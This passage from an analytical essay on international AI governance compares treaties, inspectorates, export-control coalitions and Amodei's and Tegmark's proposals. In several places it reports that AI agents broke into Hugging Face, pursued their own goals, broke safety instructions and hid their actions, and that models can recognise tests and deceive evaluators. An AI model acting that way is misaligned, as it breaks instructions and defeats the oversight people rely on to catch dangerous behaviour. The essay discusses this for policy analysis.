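- **Payments.** India and China held out until 1990, when richer members created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.
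- **Different timetables.** Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years.
- **Adjustment by vote.** Members could tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying them again.

The trade penalties and the payments worked on reluctant governments much as they did on D and E in the invented example. The different timetables fit Gilligan's argument, and they did little to weaken the agreement because the countries given more time used few CFCs then.

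The adjustment rule prevented the uneven obligations that have developed under other treaties. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, has broad membership, but members can decline later additions to its list. According to *Treaty amendment procedures*, Australia has accepted none of the 20 new substances, India has accepted eight and China eleven.

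Favourable conditions also helped the Montreal Protocol. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country followed. By the measure of Downs and colleagues, the treaty was therefore shallower than it looked, because the United States would have made some of the cuts anyway.

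The makers of advanced AI chips are as concentrated as the CFC producers were, so trade penalties could be powerful. But AI companies have no safe substitute to sell, and the US government currently thinks that strict rules would cost it more than they would save. The Montreal Protocol's methods work on reluctant outsiders, but they would not persuade the US, which has the most computing power and would have to lead the effort.

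### The draft superintelligence agreement and the UN resolution

Writers have drafted far stricter rules for AI than any government has adopted. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. A more detailed draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. This would already rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the halt could last for decades.

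Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods. The coalition would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed outside. If somebody still worked towards superintelligence, members would first try diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. They would lift the limits only after meeting conditions such as years of success in solving alignment problems, which concern making AI act as people intend.

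The draft is meant to be both broad and strict, and its method resembles the Montreal Protocol's. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to lead most states to join. They would also offer states security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions as a last resort. They think broad membership is essential, estimating that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years.

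The measures the whole world has adopted are much milder. The UN resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue has a depth close to zero, as Downs and colleagues measure it, because it does not require any developer to do anything differently.

The Assembly's text is weaker than the draft, but that does not show that a worldwide forum caused the weakness. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that the United States and China are not worried enough to halt. If those two governments formed the draft's council today, the less willing one would determine how strict the rules were, and they might agree on little more than the Assembly did. A two-member council could act faster, but that would be an advantage only if both governments became alarmed.

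Because of this, Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. These are easier to accept, but Hoffman and colleagues found no link between transparency clauses and better results in their synthesis. The Montreal Protocol also started with modest limits, but its original text included the trade ban, and the fund followed three years later. A staged AI agreement would have a better chance of becoming strict if its first version included a comparable penalty for staying out, such as losing access to advanced chips.

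## Technical competence of international bodies

Even an agreement with strong penalties needs somebody who can tell when a developer has broken it. Critics doubt that an international body could, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's own expert group, partly agrees, finding in its preliminary report that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. But this shortage also weakens the case for national regulators, so critics still have to show that a global body would be worse.

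### What an overseer of frontier AI needs

A competent overseer needs five things:

1. **Access to models and training runs.** Questioning a finished model through the interface that customers use reveals only part of its behaviour. Some methods for finding hidden aims examine the calculations inside the model, so the tester needs much deeper access.
2. **Computing power.** Rare failures appear only in large numbers of trials. If an agent attacks other systems in one run out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At eight hours a run, that is 24,000 hours of running time for a single kind of task.
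3. **Staff who could work at a laboratory.** Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so testers have to invent new ones.
4. **Protection of secrets.** An overseer may hold a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and rival governments would like to steal them.
5. **Authority to act on findings.** The overseer must be able to delay a release, or report to somebody who can.

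The UN panel has expert members but none of the other four.

### What the UN panel has published

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, said at the launch that the members wrote it in about a month and a half, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. The report surveys existing research and warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It also finds that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the test data that companies choose to share.

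Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern" because 40 scientists had to agree on them, and the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. Requiring consensus can therefore make a scientific report more cautious, much as it weakens treaties. But it also means that the panel's two American and two Chinese members support broadly the same account of the danger.

A reporter asked why the panel had not proposed a body to test models before release. He said the US government had just withdrawn and then reinstated two models. Both co-chairs answered that the panel doesn't make recommendations, and Bengio added that making them would politicise its work.

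In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

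Specialists disagreed about both publications. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai praised the panel for reaching a high degree of consensus so quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for extensive review. A cycle that long would be useless for AI, but working faster reduces scrutiny.

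Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the July report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, similarly complain that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Their complaint is somewhat unfair, since the panel did name neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credits the panel with confronting the concentration of AI power but faults it for recommending no reforms, though its mandate doesn't allow it to recommend any.

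The harder criticism of the UN Scientific Panel on AI concerns its independence. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report does not settle how the panel secures or demonstrates its independence. Ahmed (2026) later alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

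Any expert overseer would face some form of this conflict of interest, because people qualified to work at an AI laboratory often work at one. Joëlle Barral, a member of the UN's AI panel, is an executive at Google DeepMind. She told reporters in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. That may be sound scientific advice, and Ressa and Bengio made similar points, but it is also convenient for her employer.

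### Four existing bodies compared

The table compares the panel with three public bodies that governments often cite as examples to follow. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. The staff and budget figures are the latest reasonably firm ones and may have changed.

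| Body | Staff | Budget | Legal access to models | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 members, 21 named support staff (July 2026) | Gifts from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; amounts not listed | None | None of its own; one survey report and one brief |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 (2025) | About €46 million at launch (2024) | Can demand documents and access, and fine developers up to 3% of world turnover, from August 2026 | None of individual frontier models by the end of 2025 |
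| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | Results from tests of more than 30 models (2025), and some reports on single models |
| US CAISI | A few dozen (2025) | About $10 million from Congress (2024) | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | DeepSeek and Kimi models (2025); two American models jointly with Britain (2024) |

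No body has everything on the list. The EU has the strongest legal powers, but it had published no model tests by the time Britain's AISI had examined dozens of models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises that work, covering both what models can do and how well their safeguards hold up. AISI has no legal right to see any of the models. CAISI has the smallest budget of the three, although it serves the United States, which has the most important developers.

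Of the four, the EU AI Office is the most informative about international bodies, because it answers to 27 member states yet has powers that neither national institute has. The EU could grant these powers because its members, unlike the UN's, had already agreed to let common institutions make binding law.

### How the IAEA built its inspectorate

People who want an international regulator for AI usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and it opened in 1957 with no inspectors and no agreed method of inspection. India and the Soviet Union resisted strong controls in the early years. The agency's first rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors, and its first inspection took place at a Norwegian research reactor in 1962.

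The IAEA learned to inspect nuclear facilities by practising on ones that members volunteered. The United States opened some of its small reactors to the inspectors, and in 1964 a commercial power station in Massachusetts. Inspections expanded more after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Since 1980 the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, has trained IAEA inspectors to measure uranium and plutonium.

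By the mid-2020s the IAEA had roughly 300 inspectors and spent about €160 million a year on verification, covering some 1,300 facilities and other locations. The British AI institute alone had about half that budget. An international inspectorate for AI would be affordable, but the IAEA's first inspection came more than eight years after Eisenhower's proposal. If the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled every seven months, it would double about 14 times in that period.

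### What the inspectors found and missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency's worst failure was in Iraq. Its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad about twice a year during the 1980s and accounted for the material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site that the inspectors had no practical right to enter. Western intelligence agencies missed most of the programme too.

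After the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Within months they found enrichment equipment and documents on weapon design, even though Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots and held one team in a car park for four days. Member states also gave them intelligence. The agency had not become much more skilled in that time, so its earlier failure was mainly due to a lack of access.

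In 1997 the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors demand more information, visit undeclared sites and take samples to look for traces of nuclear work. States can choose whether to accept it, and more than 140 have.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has had important successes. In 1992, its samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. In March 2003, its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, and that documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search later confirmed that the agency had judged the evidence correctly.

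In Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency has been better at measuring sites it can visit than at finding hidden ones. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence agencies found a second plant, at Fordow, before Iran declared it in 2009. The agency's samples then helped show that Iran's account of its nuclear work was incomplete.

Iran gradually reduced the International Atomic Energy Agency's access. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, removed cameras in 2022, and in 2023 barred several of the most experienced inspectors, which states are allowed to do. The agency still estimated in May 2025 that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. It also reported that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents. On 12 June its board found Iran in breach of its obligations.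 Israel attacked Iran the next day, and in November 2025 the agency reported that it could no longer account for the stockpile.

The International Atomic Energy Agency knew roughly how much uranium Iran had. It lacked the power to make Iran stop enriching uranium, and skilled staff could not have given it that power.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear inspectors track a scarce physical material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb, and looks for losses of that size. An inventory would not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

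Advanced chips are more like uranium, and they are easier to find. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. But counting chips shows only where somebody could train a dangerous model. To judge the model itself, inspectors have to test it, and it may recognise the test and deceive them, a problem nuclear inspectors don't face when they weigh plutonium.

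The most serious difference is who gets inspected. The IAEA applies its strictest inspections to countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States, China and the other three recognised nuclear powers choose which sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency built on the same pattern would exempt the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models, from mandatory inspection.

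### Borrowed experts and embedded evaluators

Defenders of international bodies reply that members can lend an institution the expertise it lacks, as Los Alamos did. In AI, the British institute coordinated the AISI's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* and provided the secretariat for its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026). The UN panel cites the 2026 report for its warning that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill, so the UN is already using expertise that Britain paid for.

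International bodies that borrow experts from governments can lose them if a government withdraws, and the United States declined to back the 2026 report. Borrowed inspectors may also report to their own governments. American intelligence, for example, used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather information.

An international body could instead hire its own experts. If 200 evaluators cost $500,000 each per year, an invented but plausible figure, the total would be $100 million a year, less than the IAEA spends on verification. UN pay scales are the bigger problem, because they follow those of the best-paid national civil service, which pays far less than AI laboratories do. Members could exempt a new agency from these scales. The agency would still need legal access, which an unwilling government could refuse regardless of the agency's budget.

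Embedded private evaluators, which Amodei has proposed, might make it matter less where the institution sits. Shipping works partly this way. The International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, writes safety rules but has no ship inspectors of its own. Governments enforce the rules, often through private classification societies, which employ surveyors and know how ships fail. An AI body could similarly set standards for evaluators and read their reports without employing hundreds of researchers.

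Shipping also shows how the arrangement can go wrong, because shipowners choose and pay the societies that certify their vessels, which gives surveyors a reason to be lenient. In 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany with a valid certificate, and French courts later held the Italian society that had issued it partly responsible for the oil spill. AI companies would need to have no say in who evaluates them, and evaluators would have to report their findings to an outside body with the power to stop a release. That body could be a national regulator, a group of allied governments or a UN agency.

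## Coalitions of allied states

A group of allied governments could block a dangerous release without first persuading every other state. Dario Amodei has been proposing such a group since 2024. In every version, its members would keep advanced chips away from rivals, but he has changed his mind about what they should do with the advantage this gives them.

### From scaling quickly to slowing down

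Amodei first described the idea in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente", a term he took from the RAND Corporation. Democracies would secure their supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and share its benefits with countries that supported them (the carrot). As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated until they were better off giving up the contest. In a passage quoted in Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

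Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones in some respects and cost less to train. Some commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that companies that learn to train a model more cheaply usually spend the savings on a better one, so who gets furthest still depends on the number of chips they have.

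In the June 2026 version, Amodei wanted binding domestic rules, including outside testing and a government power to block releases, and he wanted the coalition to coordinate them. He no longer asked democracies to scale quickly. In September he went further and asked the companies to slow down. In 2024 he had wanted to use a lead to extend it, but by late 2026 he wanted to use part of it for safety.

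The September plan has three steps, and each has run into a different problem.

**Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each frontier company to check whether it trains and deploys models as it claims, with roughly the access its own risk staff have, according to The Indian Express. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI followed. But the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Shipowners likewise pay the societies that certify their ships, an arrangement that risks leniency, as the *Erika*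 illustrated.

**Democratic coordination.** Amodei concedes that some agreements between companies to slow down are legally difficult without government help, because they may break antitrust law. The American Conservative argues that the plan would create a cartel because new companies could not afford to follow the rules. Whether they could depends on how lawmakers write the rules. The June proposal would test only models above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most small firms but not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

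In his September essay, quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), Amodei argued that until democratic governments reach agreements with authoritarian ones, any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over those regimes. In November he restated this global coordination step as talks between the United States and China on AI safety, with export controls staying in place.

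### The June mechanism

The June essay gives the fullest account of how the coalition would work.

1. **Share inside.** Members would freely trade chips and the machines that make them.
2. **Deny outside.** Members would jointly keep both from adversaries. Amodei credits American controls with much of the US lead and wants allies to adopt similar ones.
3. **Align testing.** Members would coordinate their rules on dangerous models. In the domestic version, independent testers would examine large models for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If members' standards were compatible, a company would not have to satisfy ten different regulators, and police and intelligence agencies could work together against misuse.
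4. **Offer benefits.** Members would get faster access to AI's economic gains, for instance through shared approval of new drugs. They would also defend one another with AI, and against it.
5. **Admit others.** Less aligned states could join later if they met the coalition's standards, one of which would be to reject AI-powered repression.

Denying chips to countries outside the coalition is meant to pressure them to join and to limit what a reckless outsider can build. The pressure works only on countries that need the coalition's chips, and the limit holds only as long as they cannot make chips or smuggle them in. China already has about 15% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so even a coalition of every other country would leave a large amount of it outside its rules.

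The fifth step combines two largely unrelated criteria. A state could test its models carefully and still use AI to spy on its citizens. That state would be a good partner against loss of control but a bad one against tyranny, and Amodei doesn't explain which criterion matters more if they conflict.

The United States might fail the second test. Amodei would require members to have safeguards similar to those he recommends for the United States, which include banning fully autonomous weapons in law enforcement and stopping the government from buying citizens' data in bulk for surveillance. He recommends them because American law doesn't yet contain them.

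### Zelikow's plan for coalition defence

Amodei's coalition is mostly meant to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former US diplomat, and three co-authors assumed that this could fail in their December 2024 Hoover Institution report, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. They argued that companies test their models with safeguards on, but an enemy would remove the safeguards, so governments need to find out for themselves what the most dangerous systems can do, with help from the laboratories, and prepare countermeasures before an attack. The report recommended that the United States do this with its allies and keep enough frontier computing power in friendly countries.

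The two plans overlap in people as well as ideas. Two of Zelikow's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, commented on a draft of Amodei's June essay. The third, Eric Schmidt, later helped write the case for deterrence between rivals.

A defensive coalition is less vulnerable to leaks, because a smuggled chip doesn't make a vaccine or a software patch useless. But it depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. Allies can share a fix for a software flaw within hours, but Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology.

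### What CoCom achieved

The closest precedent for Amodei's supply-chain plan is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and later from China. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Without a treaty, members met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, which each country enforced under its own laws. Any member could veto another's request for an exception.

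CoCom probably slowed the Soviet Union most in computing. Soviet engineers spent years copying IBM designs, and by the 1980s Western analysts thought they were far behind. Central planning also held them back, so nobody can say how much of the gap the embargo caused. The controls also hurt the allies' own economies. A panel of the US National Academies estimated in 1987 that they had cost the American economy about $9 billion and eliminated 188,000 jobs in a single year.

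The best-known leak came from two trusted members. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the control systems. The sellers told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model. CoCom did not detect the sale and learned of it only when an employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to the committee in late 1985. The damage is disputed because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the sale.

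The members also disagreed openly. In 1957 Britain stopped applying the stricter list for China, and others followed. In 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, the British, French, West German and Italian governments backed their companies, and he gave up within months.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, and each member decides for itself what to export. Any one member can block additions to the list of controlled exports.

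### What the Nuclear Suppliers Group achieved

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of those meetings, now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004.

The group made it harder for a country to buy everything it needed to build a nuclear bomb. After the group formed, France dropped its sale to Pakistan of a plant for extracting plutonium, though heavy American pressure was a major reason. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, the group added a list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses to its export controls. From 1992 it required most buyers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear material.

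Pakistan built nuclear weapons despite the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his suppliers bought parts one by one from European companies, often choosing items that were not on export control lists. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with some parts coming from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the group. The group weakened its own rule in 2008, when the United States persuaded it to exempt India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

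The Nuclear Suppliers Group differs from CoCom in two ways that matter for AI. It included both superpowers, because neither wanted more nuclear states, and it relied on a global institution, the IAEA, whose inspectors checked what buyers did with their purchases. Suppliers can refuse to sell, but they need someone with access to the buyer's territory to find out whether a civilian customer is cheating. Critics of global bodies who cite the group as a model are therefore citing an arrangement that depends on one.

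### The controls on AI chips

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It acted first and negotiated afterwards, partly because Russia could have blocked new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Chinese companies stocked up before Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

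The rules also left gaps. Nvidia designed slower versions of its chips that fell just below the American limits, and Chinese companies could buy them until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek later trained one of its main models on such chips. Other chips were smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

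Anthropic says that export controls on advanced chips have helped give democracies a substantial lead in computing power. That is plausible, since Chinese companies have fewer of these chips than they want, but DeepSeek's success shows that a lead in chips doesn't produce an equal lead in models. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the idea that a government can govern AI by governing computing power, and objects to the belief that whoever first reaches human-level AI wins everything.

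The controls have depended more on the president than on the allies. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which earlier rules had blocked, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Amodei objected strongly, and according to Mowshowitz he now supports three bills in Congress that would tighten the controls. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a say over chip sales to China.

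### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the coalition that most resembles Amodei's. The United States launched it in December 2025 to build a trusted supply chain for AI, including minerals, energy and data centres. On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. In it, they declare their "common understanding" of what they must protect.

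They want to protect sensitive technologies, a term that covers software, materials and knowledge as well as goods, and the critical infrastructure that AI supply chains need. Five proposed working groups would deal with

- policies that favour innovation;
- the adoption of AI in important industries;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- safe harbours and security hubs for those supply chains;
- the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the US administration's term for advanced AI.

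These aims contain no safety obligation for frontier developers. No government promises to test models before release, report incidents or limit training. The signatories are concerned about outsiders who might steal, buy up or cut off technology. The news report *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) mentions "misuse", but alongside unauthorised transfer. The fifth working group could take up model safety, but the first group's mandate conflicts with that goal.

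The signatories commit to little, even on protecting technology. They reaffirm that cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies" is important, which leaves each government with its own policies. CoCom went further because its members kept a common list.

Some of the most important supplier countries also did not sign Pax Silica in San Francisco. The Netherlands did not sign, although TRT Haber's *ABD ve 9 ülke, yapay zekada tedarik zinciri ve altyapı güvenliği için* describes it as a member. It is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes most of those chips, did not sign either. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates did, and both are monarchies that allow little political opposition. Pax Silica has chosen members for their money, energy and place in the supply chain, and has not applied the test on repression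 that Amodei proposed.

Pax Silica's benefits do not appeal to everyone either. A government can want AI investment that people living near the site oppose. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### Tegmark's suicide race

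Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI safety, called the entente a delusion soon after Amodei first proposed it. His argument has four steps:

1. Developers will probably build AI that matches humans at essentially all cognitive tasks before anyone knows how to control it.
2. If the West races for that technology, China will almost certainly race too.
3. Both will cut corners on safety in order to win.
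4. Whoever wins will therefore lose control of the result, and everyone else will suffer with them.

Tegmark calls the AI race between the United States and China a "suicide race" because the first to finish would ruin both countries, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He proposes that each country set national safety standards out of self-interest. Both could then go ahead with AI that people can control, which he calls "tool AI", and forbid AI that they can't. Once both had standards, they could harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

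A reader who replied to the essay identified the main crux as whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that restraint by democracies leaves a 10% chance of losing control of AI and a 30% chance of lasting domination by an authoritarian state, while racing changes these to 25% and 10%. Racing then adds 15 points of the first risk and removes 20 points of the second, so it is the better choice unless losing control is at least a third worse than authoritarian domination (20 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.33). Tegmark thinks the risk of losing control is much higher than 25% if companies simply keep scaling, so for him racing is clearly the worse choice.

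Amodei has since accepted part of the criticism. He dropped the call to scale quickly, and in his September essay he warned of a race to the bottom. He hasn't accepted the second step, though, and the evidence on it is mixed. Chinese companies were building frontier models before anyone proposed an entente, so Western restraint might not stop them. Tegmark's plan also requires China to adopt strict standards without knowing that the United States will. In its final stage, the two countries impose their standards on everyone else, which would also be a coalition, but one that includes China.

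### How a coalition looks from Beijing

In a security dilemma, one state's attempt to make itself safer makes a rival feel less safe, and the rival's response leaves both worse off. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks how China would react if the Americans got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He also asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination, when war also depends on things like factories, energy and logistics.

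Chinese state media have been hostile to such coalitions. The *Global Times* described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the Pax Silica signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain.

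Beijing has reason to doubt that the controls are mainly about safety. Amodei's 2024 proposal openly sought military superiority, and his 2026 version still aims to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. A reader in Beijing would not expect the coalition to lift its controls once China had adopted good safety tests. Shultz also complains that Amodei assumes without evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI.

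On the other hand, China had begun spending heavily on its own chip industry by 2014, eight years before the American controls. The controls may have made that effort more urgent, but they did not start it. A coalition could also reduce the fear by stating what a country must do to get chips and then keeping its word. The Nuclear Suppliers Group came closer to this than CoCom did, because its members would sell civilian technology to buyers who accepted inspection, while CoCom offered the Soviet Union no such terms.

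### Ryan on verification and legitimacy

In a reply to Amodei for the Toda Peace Institute, the former UN official Jordan Ryan argues that verification requires access to the places where the risk is, and that much of the risk may be in countries that a coalition distrusts and keeps out. He also argues that rules are legitimate only if the people who must follow them had some part in writing them. He points out that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only as a recipient of benefits, though countries with weak hospitals and poor cyber defences could suffer most from an engineered disease or an attack on their networks. Ryan thinks excluding others especially harms democracies, because their claim to write rules rests on letting others take part.

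Ryan's point about verification is the more serious one for people who fear catastrophe. A coalition can inspect its own members, which would be very useful while they have most of the computing power. But refusing to sell China chips doesn't let the coalition inspect it. Intelligence agencies can find large data centres, but satellites can't show whether the developers inside have tested a model for signs of deception.

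His point about legitimacy is weaker as an argument about whether a coalition would work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group wrote its rules without the buyers, who complained for decades but mostly complied because they wanted the reactors. But those buyers could not make the goods themselves. If efficient algorithms let more countries train dangerous models with chips they already own, the coalition will have less to withhold and will depend more on their consent.

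### Whether allies can rely on Washington

A coalition that shares chips gives its largest supplier the power to cut off the other members. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy AI chips almost freely, China and other adversaries could buy none, and all other countries faced limits. The limits applied to Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, and to Israel and Singapore. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, so governments that had begun to plan around it had to start again.

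The H200 decision raised a different doubt. Japan and the Netherlands had given up sales of chipmaking equipment to China at Washington's request, and then Washington let an American company sell China better chips in return for a share of the money. Allies that expect such reversals have reason to limit their own sacrifices. Trump's refusal to slow development also leaves allies unsure what they would be joining. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he has said "whoever wins AI wins", and thinks countries outside the contest could lose influence over the rules.

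Allies still join. They may think joining an unreliable coalition is better than staying out, or that they can use it to become less dependent. Israel's government describes the San Francisco Declaration as "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which members work together and rely less on external suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. If members took that idea seriously, they would also want alternatives to American chips and models, and the coalition would have less influence over them.

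### Gridlock and weak rules inside the club

Small groups are not free of the problems that critics find in large ones. The table compares the precedents with the two AI coalitions.

| Coalition | Members | How it decides | Common duties | Main weakness so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–1994) | 17 at its largest | Any member can veto an exception | A shared list of banned exports | Secret sales by members' companies; open quarrels over China and the pipeline |
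| Nuclear Suppliers Group (since 1975) | 48 | Consensus | Conditions on nuclear sales, including inspection of buyers | Khan's purchases; the exemption for India |
| Pax Silica (since 2025) | 10 signed in San Francisco | No voting rule in the declaration's stated aims | None on AI safety | Key suppliers did not sign |
| Amodei's coalition (proposed) | Democracies first | Coordination among sovereign states | Shared controls and compatible tests | Depends on American consent |

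Gridlock is less likely with ten members than with 193, but consensus still gives each member a veto. Unlike in a treaty conference, the veto in CoCom applied to exceptions, so a deadlock kept the embargo in place. An AI coalition could do the same by barring members from exporting certain chips, or releasing models above some threshold, unless the others approve. A deadlock would then block the export or release. But Amodei says that each nation would retain full authority over its own affairs, which seems to rule out a veto by allies over an American release.

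Weak rules are the more immediate problem. Underdal's law applies to any group that needs its least willing member, and an allied coalition on frontier AI needs the United States. Several likely members already have stricter rules than the United States. The European Union has binding rules for the most capable models, and South Korea has a law that puts safety duties on the largest ones. The American government has so far preferred voluntary reviews and the voluntary White House accord. If the coalition agreed on common tests now, they could be only as strict as the United States would accept, and companies might cite them to argue that the European rules were excessive.

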